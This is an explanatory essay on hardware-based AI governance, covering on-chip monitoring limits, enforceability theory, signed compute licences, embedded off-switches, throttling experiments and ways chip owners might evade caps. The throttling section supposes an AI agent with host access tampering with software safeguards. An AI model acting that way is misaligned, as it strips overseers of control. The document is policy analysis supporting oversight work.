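# What hardware can and cannot enforce on AI behavior

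## What a chip can observe and what rules about behavior require

Hardware-enabled governance of AI uses computer chips, or devices attached to them, to carry out rules about how people train and run AI models. The chips are AI accelerators, which are processors, such as data-centre GPUs, built for the arithmetic behind these models. Regulators already set thresholds for that arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A United States executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both relied on developers' own figures.

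A check inside the chip would remove some of that reliance. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that much of the necessary technology already exists. On-chip features keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses similar ones to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

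Such hardware is suited to device-checkable rules, which are rules whose violation shows up in something the device itself measures, such as a count, a time, a signature or a voltage. A semantic rule is one whose violation depends on what a computation, a text or an action means, or on what it leads to in the world. "Do not help anyone build a weapon" is a semantic rule. The perception gap is the difference between what a device measures and what a semantic rule is about.

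### From voltage to meaning

An AI system can be measured at different levels, the lowest of which consists of electrical and thermal readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that NVIDIA GPUs since the Pascal generation supply nine basic readings without slowing the work in progress: how busy the processor is, how busy its memory is, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction on the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer. These readings show how hard the chip is working, but none gives access to the program, the data or the model's weights (the numbers that training sets).

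Ansari reports that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator contains counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses and the bytes that move to other chips. NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and they are accessible through firmware, the low-level software that controls a device's hardware. An owner who can alter the firmware may be able to alter the counts, so the counts can be worthless as evidence against that owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) starts from the premise that current GPUs expose little telemetry an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful adversary can modify or virtualise those GPUs.

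A chip can also compare files with hashes and signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file and anyone with the matching public key can check. These checks rely on a root of trust, which is a key and a small circuit that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. The root of trust also lets the hardware issue an attestation, a signed report of which firmware, software or data it loaded, and run work in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. These methods identify files bit for bit, but they don't show whether the model in a file gives dangerous advice.

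The level above files is tokens, the numbered fragments of text that language models take in and put out. An ordinary processor (CPU) next to the accelerator normally converts words to tokens, so the accelerator receives only numbers. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) lists vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, three widely used programs for serving models, as working this way. The GPU can also do the conversion, as it does in the experimental system in *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026), where the tokenization calls took up at most 6.7% of the GPU's time in the heavier of two tests. But a GPU that holds the text still can't distinguish a recipe from a warning, because tokenization only translates strings into numbers.

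The top level consists of what an output means and what effects it has. A paragraph on culturing a bacterium may belong to a lecture or a weapons manual. Its effects depend on who reads it, and they happen later, outside the data centre.

A fair objection is that the model processes meaning as numbers in the accelerator's own memory, so in some sense the information is on the chip. Extracting it is the work of interpretability research, the study of what a network's internal numbers represent. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, describes these techniques as inadequate for reliably verifying a system's inner workings to other parties. Better techniques would narrow the gap between what a chip can observe and what the rules require, but the chip would only be running a program that interprets the numbers, for example as "dangerous biology",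 and people would have to train, test and correct that program.

### Why a harmful request looks like a harmless one

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer mainly multiplies a list of numbers x, which represents the text so far, by a large table of weights W. Only the values in x change from one request to the next. *FlashQuant* (2026) notes that such matrix multiplications dominate both the operation count and the running time of typical language-model work. *DECA* (2025) reports that when Llama2-70B runs on a CPU server, one class of these multiplications takes between 86% and 97.5% of the time needed to produce the next token, depending on memory type, input length and batch size.

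Suppose one person asks a model how to grow yeast and another asks how to grow a pathogen. The two requests are the same length in tokens, and so are the two answers. If the model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token, the chip uses the same tables of weights in the same order for both requests, and its operation counters advance by the same amount.

Energy use also seems to depend little on what a text is about. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) derives a four-parameter formula for the energy a GPU uses on a request and tests it on 13 dense models running on H100s. The formula uses only features of the model's architecture and the lengths of the input and output, yet it accounts for 96.9% of the variance, with an average error of about 12%. That error leaves room for small effects of content, and content could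 have a larger effect in "mixture-of-experts" models, where the text influences which weights are used. Refusals also tend to be short, and length affects energy readings, but plenty of harmless answers are short too. Even if the readings revealed something about a text's subject, they would fall well short of showing that the text was harmful.

Harmful answers also take little computation. As a rule of thumb, a dense model spends about two operations per weight on each token, so a model with 70 billion weights spends roughly 2.8 × 10^14 operations on an answer of 2,000 tokens. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses the manufacturer's figure of 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second for the peak rate of NVIDIA's A100, an accelerator from 2020. At that rate, one chip could do the computation for the whole answer in less than a second. Any cap on the amount of computation that blocked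 this answer would also block nearly everything else.

### Preventing, limiting and reporting

In this literature, "enforcement" can mean preventing, limiting or reporting an act. A device prevents an act when it stops it from taking effect, as when a chip refuses to load unsigned firmware. It limits an act when it permits it only up to some amount, as with a compute licence, a signed permission that lets a chip work up to a set quantity or date. It reports an act when it produces evidence, as in attestation, and leaves the response to somebody else. Even an accurate attestation that a chip ran a forbidden model stops nothing unless a person or program receives it, has the power to act and acts soon enough.

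Many proposals combine these functions, and then it matters who or what sends the trigger, the signal that tells the mechanism to act. A remote off-switch can stop any computation, including a semantically forbidden one, provided that somebody has recognised the computation as forbidden. The same is true of a guarantee processor, a proposed secure processor that sits beside the accelerator and checks the accelerator's work against rules. In an older arrangement used in factories, the trigger is a physical measurement. When a sensor reading crosses a limit, a safety PLC (a certified industrial controller) puts the machine into a safe state, often power off, in which it can do no harm. Engineers grade such functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how rarely they may fail when needed.

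*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) separates observation from judgment in its design for governing AI agents, programs in which a model acts through tools. One part of the verifier attests facts, such as what the hardware ran. A separate part judges meaning, including whether harm occurred, and people can challenge its findings of harm. The outcome informs a decision to issue or withhold a signed compute licence, which the chip then enforces by itself. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms. A judgment made after the event can stop the next run, but that is little help if the first run has already caused such harm.

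### The theory of enforceable rules

Computer security has a body of theory on what monitoring can achieve. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms that observe a system's steps as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a rule. These include firewalls, operating-system kernels, and most of the hardware-based mechanisms that researchers had described by then.

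Write σ for one execution of the system, a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Schneider showed that a rule enforceable in this way must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each execution on its own. There is a test P(σ), true or false, and the system complies if P(σ) is true for every execution it can produce.
2. A breach is beyond repair. If P is false for some finite sequence τ, it is false for every continuation of τ.
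3. A breach shows after finitely many steps. If P(σ) is false, then for some number i, P is already false for the first i steps of σ.

Rules that meet all three conditions are "safety properties", which require that some definite bad thing never happens. This technical term is narrower than "AI safety". Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it halts the system at any attempt to send in the second state. A ban on information leaking from variable x to variable y fails condition 1, because whether y reveals x in this run depends on what y would have been in other runs. A rule that nobody waits forever for a resource fails condition 3, because any wait, however long, might still end.

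A monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. Schneider compares two deadlines that are both safety properties. A monitor can enforce "No user waits more than N execution steps" by halting the system, since no more steps then occur. This does not work for "No user waits more than N seconds", because time keeps passing after the system halts.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012; journal version 2013) turned this observation into a general condition. It divides events into controllable ones, which a monitor can block, and those the monitor can only observe, such as clock ticks. A rule is enforceable only if every breach traces back to a controllable event. "After a failed login, no login for three time units" meets this condition because the monitor can observe the failure, count the ticks and block the login. "Deliver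 within three time units of every request" fails it because the breach occurs on a tick, and the monitor can neither stop the tick nor make the delivery.

More capable monitors, such as the "edit automata" described in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), can suppress, replace or insert actions as well as halt a system, and they enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows a limit on their use with AI agents. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment back until the confirmation comes. A gate that must allow or block each action immediately, before an irreversible effect, cannot wait for the confirmation.

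### Three tests, and three rules to try them on

These results yield three questions to ask about any rule and device. Does the breach show in something the device measures? Does it show in time? Can the device stop the event that completes it? The first question is easy to overlook in the theory, because Schneider's monitors are given their inputs and apply tests that a computer can evaluate. But Schneider does warn that the ban on sending after reading works only if somebody has identified every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

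| Rule | Does the breach show in a measurement? | In time? | Can the device stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10^21 operations | Yes, in a counter | Yes, before the excess operation | Yes, by halting the arithmetic |
| Run only signed firmware | Yes, the signature check fails | Yes, before the firmware starts | Yes, by refusing to load it |
| Do not help make a pathogen | No | Not in the chip's readings; sometimes in the text | Yes, given a trigger from elsewhere |

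The limit on operations is close to an ideal case. A counter needs only 70 bits to count to 10^21. One A100 at its peak rate would take about 37 days to reach the limit. A thousand of them would reach the same total in 53 minutes, with each chip's counter at a thousandth of the limit. If the rule applies to a whole project, somebody has to add up the chips' counts, because no single count shows the breach. A small change of wording can also make the rule unenforceable. A chip can enforce "stop after 10^21 operations" but not "complete a safety evaluation within a week", for the reason Basin and colleagues give about the clock.

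The firmware rule passes all three tests, but a valid signature shows only that someone with the key approved these exact bits. If the key's owner approves flawed firmware, or a thief steals the key and signs other firmware, the chip loads it without breaking the rule. The check must also be out of reach of the software it governs, which Schneider lists as an assumption behind every monitor of this kind.

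A chip can stop producing output at any moment, but it has no reading that distinguishes when the pathogen rule requires it to stop. The right moment is also hard to identify, because help can come in one answer that contains a complete protocol or build up over many requests that look innocent one by one. Whether it was help at all may depend on what the person does afterwards.

In Ray's analysis, spending caps and access revocations can be checked exactly, but a condition such as "this email contains personal data" needs a judge that makes mistakes. For a fixed stream of cases, the lowest achievable rate of false alarms at a given rate of misses depends only on the information the judge receives, so combining rules that use the same information cannot lower it. Suppose a judge receives only a chip's power readings and counts, and these have the same distribution for harmful and harmless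 requests. A rule that blocks 95% of the harmful requests must then also block 95% of the harmless ones. Giving the judge the text of the requests can reduce these false alarms.

Judges that can read the text are software, usually language models. *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for AI agents, shows how a designer can restrict what they decide. For the task "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice", ordinary code checks that the agent sends only one email and sends it to Alice. A language model then decides only whether the email is a faithful summary. An attacker may fool the model, but its answer can only narrow what the code already permits, so the email cannot go to anyone else. Such designs limit the damage from a wrong judgment but don't make the judgment reliable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no existing verification strategy that is sound, complete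 and scalable, handles meaning, and preserves usefulness all at once.

Hardware can enforce a semantic rule without interpreting anything by enforcing a stricter rule. This follows from Schneider's theory, because a monitor that enforces the stricter rule also enforces every rule implied by it. In the extreme case, a chip that never runs can't help anyone make a pathogen. Less drastically, a chip could run only models whose hashes are on an approved list, after people had tested those models for dangerous biological knowledge. The chip can check the hashes exactly, and the testers have already done the interpreting. But the chip would also block every harmless model nobody has tested and run any dangerous model the testers wrongly approved.

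### How much of this exists

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, offers the broadest survey of what engineers could build. He reviewed the compute-governance literature from 2022 to 2026, along with engineering work on hardware security and chip supply chains, and merged overlapping proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. The label "hardware-level" fits them only loosely, since they include export controls, identity checks on cloud customers and visits by inspectors. He graded each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels (TRL), an engineering scale that runs from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a proven system. Where sources disagreed, he took the more cautious view. Some mechanisms have more than one grade because he graded their versions differently.

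| Grade | TRL | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Cloud providers' usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Chip registries, location checks in software, attestation with commercial TEEs |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | On-chip operation counting, proof of training, guarantee processors, hardware off-switches, hardware-enforced licences |
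| Speculative | 1 | Training runs that several parties must jointly approve by cryptographic key, on-chip networking limits |

Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four settings: domestic regulation, agreements between two states, a multilateral treaty with a verification body, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators can do a good deal with existing mechanisms. A treaty body has to check states that may be hiding something, so it would need on-chip counting, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches, all of which still require research. His main finding is therefore that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. This is true of the core technical mechanisms more than of his full list for treaties, which also includes physical inspection, which is deployable now, and supply-chain controls, which are partly deployable.

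CNAS estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari adds four years for wide deployment, for a total of six to eight years or more. In that time, he warns, chip manufacturing may spread beyond the few countries and firms whose cooperation would make it possible to require these mechanisms.

The grades are one author's reading of published work, as he acknowledges, rather than the judgment of an expert panel. Secret or proprietary projects may be more advanced. The grades also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberate evasion. These programs use a chip's readings to infer what kind of job it is running. Rahman and Tajdari published such tests in June.

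A readiness grade also does not measure the perception gap. An off-switch could reach the top of the scale and still need somebody to decide when to use it. Ansari makes a related point when he argues that controls tied to training compute must eventually be paired with evaluations of a model's capabilities or outputs. Most of his 20 mechanisms concern training, but a request for help with a pathogen arrives at inference, when a finished model is answering users. He found almost no governance mechanisms for that stage in the literature.

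## Licences that limit how much a chip may compute

A limit on operations is more useful to a regulator if an outside party can raise it, or decline to raise it, long after the chip is sold. Offline licensing is a proposal to do this through compute licences, without a permanent network connection. A regulator or the chip's maker signs each licence. The chip verifies the signature, counts down the licensed operations as it works, and stops or slows at zero until its owner obtains another licence. Compute licences are separate from export licences, which governments give to companies that sell chips abroad.

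O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide any such licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter could track operations, clock cycles, energy, running time, or the bytes sent to memory and to other chips. The choice affects how an owner could evade the limit. For instance, a meter on the floating-point circuits alone would miss matrix multiplications done in integer arithmetic.

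### What happens inside the chip

The plainest design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, and it could reach chips already in use as a firmware update. It counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Each licence contains an allowance in cycles, the identity number of one chip, a serial number and the regulator's signature. The process runs as follows:

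1. The chip starts up and checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. The regulator's public key is part of that firmware, so an owner who swaps the key breaks the signature.
2. The chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the identity number matches, the serial number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable (a negative number fails) and the regulator's signature is valid.
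3. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.
4. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for this kind of chip, would use them up in just under a week. The scheme works in a data centre with no internet connection, because the owner can email the regulator a list of chip numbers and bring the licences in by hand.

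None of the five steps depends on what the chip is computing. Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some GPUs in 2021, because those had to distinguish one workload from another. Petrie suggests that when the owner applies for a licence, the regulator could ask who the owner is, where the chips are and what they are for, but the chip cannot check the answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for guarantee processors, treats it as an advantage that an authority can refuse a renewal over conduct that no device can observe, such as a breach of some regulation. Chandra and colleagues conclude that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, so custody of the key is a basic assumption of the scheme rather than an engineering detail.

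The designs differ on what a chip should do when its allowance reaches zero. Petrie's chip halts, while in a version published by the research organisation RAND in 2024 and summarised by Ansari, the chip slows to 1% of its performance. Suppose a chip normally sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At 1% of that speed, training that normally takes a month would take more than eight years. But the slowed chip could still do the arithmetic for a 2,000-token answer from a model with 70 billion weights in 70 seconds. The RAND version would make large-scale training impractical but leave enough capacity for an occasional harmful answer.

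### Cheating the meter

An owner can try to exceed the licence by installing older firmware, which may lack the licensing code, or by using a licence twice. To block older firmware, the chip needs rollback protection, a counter that only goes up and sets the oldest version the chip will run. The same sort of counter stops an owner from reusing a licence. Petrie would build the licence counter from fuses that the chip burns one by one, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare, so each licence would have to last longer. NVIDIA's public documentation indicates that the H100 has signed firmware and rollback protection, but not how much secure memory is left for recording licences.

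An owner who had saved up a year's supply of licences could go on computing for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring an attestation that the chip has used its old licences before it gets new ones. Even then, a refusal takes effect only when the chip's last licence runs out. Short licences reduce this delay but give honest owners more paperwork. In the firmware design, an owner also loses whatever remains of a licence each time the chip powers down.

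An attacker could also physically tamper with the wires that feed the meter. Comparing several meters can expose this, provided that a mismatch carries a penalty, such as cancelling the rest of the allowance. CNAS suggests that tamper-evident chips, on which an attack leaves lasting marks, could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

Rohlf (2024), in a critical essay on these schemes, compares them to the copy protection on films and games. He disputes CNAS's example of the iPhone, arguing that a state trying to escape export controls would invest far more than anyone spends on unlocking a phone. He thinks the important question is how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips. An attacker can unlock every chip with a single exploit if they all share a software flaw, but the cost rises with each chip if every one needs its own laboratory work.

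### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of "security blocks" through the circuitry of a new accelerator. Each block performs a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or steering packets of data left or right, but only while it has allowance left. The aim is to make an attacker work on every chip individually, disabling most of its blocks without damaging the circuits they contain.

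A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers up. To refill it, the block generates a random 128-bit number, called a nonce, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that nonce alone, and the block checks the signature using a public key built into its wiring. An old licence fails because it contains the wrong nonce. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences per block per day, would go through about 36 trillion nonces in five years. Even then, the chance that a new nonce repeats an old one would be about 10^-25.

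The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of each block. A compact version takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

That calculation is correct, but each block may turn out larger. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be tight once designers add detectors for voltage glitches (brief disturbances meant to make a circuit skip a check) and defences against attackers who read secrets from a chip's power use or timing. Leaked secrets are of little concern in the main design, which stores only a public key, but glitches are a real threat to it. Even blocks four times as large would take up only 2% of the chip's transistors. The design work is probably a bigger obstacle than the extra transistors, since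 Petrie concedes that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout, and a faulty block could stop a customer's work.

In case somebody breaks the signature scheme, Petrie would add other kinds of block, including one that uses no cryptography. That block stores 10,000 secret bits, which the authority also knows, and each monthly licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most half the bits and must guess about 25 of the next 50. There are 2^25 combinations, so trying them all at one guess a second takes about a year.

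A thief who gets the authority's private key can sign unlimited licences, no matter how many blocks there are. To defend against this, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips.

### Reusing existing counters, and what engineers have built

A cheaper option is to add a licensed maximum to the performance counters that the H100 already has. The three designs compare as follows:

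| Design | What it counts | What has to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence | Clock cycles | Firmware | One flaw can unlock every chip; physical attack |
| Existing counters with a limit | Operations, instructions, memory and link traffic | Some added logic | NVIDIA built the counters for debugging, and firmware can reach them |
| Security blocks | Uses of the small circuit in each block | The chip itself | Years to design and deploy; no single protective enclosure |

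Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest of the on-chip meters against a determined adversary, but good enough for domestic regulation of cloud companies that cooperate. The blocks are much harder to defeat, but they don't directly count floating-point operations, the quantity that laws refer to. A block that steers packets counts packets, so somebody has to work out how many floating-point operations usually go with each one.

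The closest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, a scheme for Xeon server processors. Intel sold chips with certain circuits switched off, including ones that speed up data analysis, and customers activated them by paying either a one-time fee or according to use. Intel's technical documentation describes how the hardware could issue an attestation covering two certificates, one for its state and one for its meter. A large manufacturer has therefore already combined paid activation, metering and signed reports in a server chip. But On Demand controlled extra features rather than the chip's basic ability to compute, and its customers had little reason to attack the hardware. They still disliked the scheme, mainly because they felt they were paying twice for circuits they already owned. Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills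 controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* describes as a sign that the company has abandoned the scheme.

Research prototypes address related problems, but none of those below is a data-centre accelerator that counts its own work against a signed allowance. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post on hardware security, reports that developers demonstrated an early guarantee processor in November 2024, though it was not ready for deployment. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, presents a switch that disables or slows a GPU when an outside monitor sends a signal. *WADJET* (November 2026) covers authorising whole jobs on accelerators made from FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can reconfigure. Petrie estimated in April 2024 that a firmware version of such a licence could be in use within a year. Two years later, Ansari still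 listed hardware-enforced licences among the mechanisms without a working prototype.

### A month's allowance on 10,000 chips

If 10,000 chips equally share a training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, each chip performs 10^21 operations. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40% of the H100's rated peak for 16-bit arithmetic, this takes about 29 days.

In Petrie's firmware design, the same month comes to a little over 4 × 10^15 clock cycles, or between four and five of the example licences. The number of operations per cycle can change, however. If the developer's engineers improve their software and sustain 6 × 10^14 operations a second, the same number of cycles yields 1.5 × 10^25 operations. A licence in cycles effectively limits running time, which Petrie chose as a simple basis for regulation.

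With the same allowance of 10^21 operations per chip, a company running a chatbot on a model with 70 billion weights could produce about 3.6 million answers of 2,000 tokens on each chip, or about 36 billion on all 10,000 chips. An answer containing a protocol for making a pathogen would use no more of the allowance than a recipe of the same length. A group training a model to design toxins could also use the allowance, and its meters would fall just as the chatbot company's do.

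### A running total compared with a speed limit

US export controls also limit computation through hardware, but they restrict how fast each chip can calculate or exchange data, whereas a licence limits the running total of computation. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the controls apply to chips above certain performance levels, so a manufacturer can stay outside them by making a slower chip. NVIDIA did this for the Chinese market with the H800, which had slower links to other chips. After the United States tightened the rules, it did so again with the H20, which had slower arithmetic.

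A rate limit built into the silicon needs no meter, signing key or renewal authority, so it avoids most of the attacks on licences. But it doesn't cap the total number of operations. A chip with a seventh of the speed in the example above would take about 200 days to perform 10^21 operations, and in five years it would perform nine times that many. An owner could also buy seven times as many chips and, if the links between them were fast enough, finish in the original 29 days.

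A static limit on a chip's performance is permanent. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that such limits are of no use to someone who wants to run the most advanced models normally and restrict the chip only when necessary. A licence comes closer to meeting this need, since a chip with a valid licence runs at full speed.

### Does compute stand in for danger?

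Any cap on computation assumes that more computation means more risk. The case for this begins with scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves in a regular way as developers add computing power, data and weights. O'Gara and colleagues report that GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much training compute as the first GPT model of 2018. Rohlf accepted that larger models do better on benchmarks but objected that people mostly assumed, and almost never showed, that they were more dangerous. Later in 2024, OpenAI found that its o1 model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat, which met the company's threshold for medium risk. This supports a link between capability and danger, but it is weaker support for a link between training compute and danger, because o1's distinguishing feature was that it did more computing while answering.

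The EU's threshold relies on the second link. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and requires its developer to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Developers may legally exceed the threshold, so it triggers scrutiny but does not cap compute. It also applies to a model rather than a chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise defines the quantity to be capped as the operations that contributed to a final set of weights. A chip's meter counts those operations together with failed experiments, other customers' jobs and ordinary chatbot traffic, so somebody has to separate them.

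A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow and algorithms improve. Compute for the largest training runs has doubled about every six months, according to figures that Ansari cites. At that pace, raising the threshold to 10^26, as some researchers recommend, would make up for about 20 months of growth. But better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability requires. If they halved it every year, a model that needs 10^25 operations today would need 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, or the monthly allowances of 1,250 chips instead of 10,000. The regulator would then have to lower the cap to block the same capability, even as the compute used by ordinary projects rose towards it.

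Developers can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer could train a teacher above the legal threshold, never release it, and sell a student below the threshold. Chip licences would partly close this loophole, because training the teacher uses up the developer's allowance even if the teacher is never released. They would do much less to restrict a student whose teacher someone else had trained and published.

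A developer can also get around a threshold by splitting the work. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In a RAND model of evasion, a developer could in theory present that training as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. The chips can also be in different buildings. *Toward a Global Regime* cites research from Google DeepMind that cut traffic between chips in large-scale training by a factor of 100, and Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

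Licences are better than separate counters at detecting a computation split across many chips, because the authority that signs them can add up what it has issued. Ten thousand licences for 10^21 operations each total 10^25, wherever the chips are. An evader then has to hide who owns the chips, for example by dividing them among 20 companies that each apply for 5 × 10^23 operations. Establishing whether those companies are really one project takes evidence about their contracts, money and people, which a signature check doesn't provide.

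Computation at the time of use is harder to fit into the argument, because a model that reasons at length, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best answer, can do things that its training compute would not predict. Unlike a threshold on training, a licence counts this computation. But the same allowance also covers harmless answers, so a regulator could not limit one without limiting the other.

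Supporters of hardware controls can accept much of this and still argue that a coarse cap restrains the largest projects. O'Gara and colleagues argue for targeting only those projects. In early 2025, they counted no more than a handful of developers at the frontier, typically with more than 100,000 H100s each. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips would use up an allowance of 10^25 operations in less than three days. A project of that size would have to keep returning to the authority for more, and it could not easily pass for a group of small firms. The burden on everyone else could be light, since high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and few companies design or manufacture them.

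This reply is strong if the worry is that the next and largest training run will produce a dangerous new capability. A cap could delay that run and give people time to test what already exists. But this depends on most of the world's fast chips having the mechanism, and manufacturers are still making chips without it. Rohlf even says that there is no protection unless every capable GPU is covered. That seems too strong for a project that needs 100,000 chips, but about right for one that needs 100.

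The cap fails for smaller projects. Ansari cites work by Puri showing that models well below the thresholds can already pose significant safety risks. Puri also warns that lowering the thresholds far enough to block these models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses.

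## Switching off or slowing a running chip

An off-switch can stop or slow a chip after something has gone wrong, whereas a compute licence sets its limit before anyone knows how the chip will use its allowance. The mechanism that stops or slows the computation is separate from the trigger that activates it.

### Three ways to stop a chip

The simplest way to stop a running chip is to cut its power. Whoever controls the electricity can do this today without changing the chip, and no software can prevent it. The chip's working memory soon loses its contents, including the model's weights and any unfinished answers, and a training run loses its progress since the last checkpoint. Copies on disk survive, so anyone who has one can restart the model on other hardware. Opening a circuit breaker also cuts power to everything else on the circuit, which may include machines running other customers'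 jobs, network switches and the machines that were recording what happened.

Remote disablement stops a particular chip by sending it a signed command. The sender can target one chip among thousands without being on site. But the command works only if the chip receives it, so an owner who wants to keep computing can block it by disconnecting the chip from the network.

With compute licences, a chip stops when its permission lapses, so an owner who blocks messages only makes it stop sooner. But the chip runs until its last licence expires, and shorter licences make honest customers more dependent on the authority staying in service. If licences last an hour, a two-hour fault at the authority halts every chip it licenses.

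All three methods act on a whole chip or more. The software that serves a model can drop one user's request or end one agent's session, which disrupts other users far less. The case for a hardware switch is therefore strongest when nobody can rely on that software, for instance because the AI system may have tampered with it.

### Slowing instead of stopping

An AI agent with broad access to its host computer can run commands and change files, so it may be able to reach safeguards that run on the same machine. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Haiyue Ma and three Princeton colleagues therefore want a control that no software can see or change. They think a full shutdown suits only threats that are certain and severe, and propose a throttle with several levels for uncertain cases.

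The team tested the idea in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a GPU cycle by cycle, set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100. The workloads were the main calculations of three language models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. The team concentrated on how data reaches the arithmetic circuits rather than on the circuits themselves, because changing those would be costly and would slow other kinds of work. An A100 has a small, fast "shared memory" inside each core, a larger L2 cache that all the cores use, and main memory, or DRAM. An interconnect carries data between the cores and the L2 cache.

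The team tried ten controls. They cut each resource in steps to one eighth of its normal level or, for delays, raised the delay to eight times normal. Nine of them gave these results at the deepest setting:

| Control | Loss of speed when processing a prompt | Loss of speed when generating tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |
| L2 cache response rate | 66% | 19% |
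| Shared-memory access | 63% | 17% |
| Interconnect clock | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache clock | 70% | 30% |
| DRAM clock | 60% | 68% |
| DRAM delay | 12% | 36% |
| DRAM bus width | 34% | 51% |

The team chose the first four for detailed design. The clocks had large effects too, but slowing them affects nearly everything the chip does. The team rejected the tenth control, another way of shrinking the L2 cache, because deeper cuts did not always make the chip slower.

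### Why prompts and answers respond to different controls

A language model processes a prompt in one pass, with all the tokens going through each table of weights together. The simulated prompts had 4,096 tokens, so the chip could use each weight 4,096 times after fetching it. This gives the cores enough arithmetic to do while they wait for data, so a longer delay barely slows them. But the cores repeatedly use the same data in the L2 cache, and when the cache is too small to hold that data, the chip has to keep fetching it from DRAM.

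Generating an answer is different because each token depends on the one before. The chip goes through all the weights to produce one token per user, and then starts again. Even with 128 users' requests combined, as in the simulation, it uses each weight only 128 times per pass. Shrinking the cache has hardly any effect because the chip reuses so little data. The chip also has too little arithmetic to do while it waits, so a longer delay slows the whole process.

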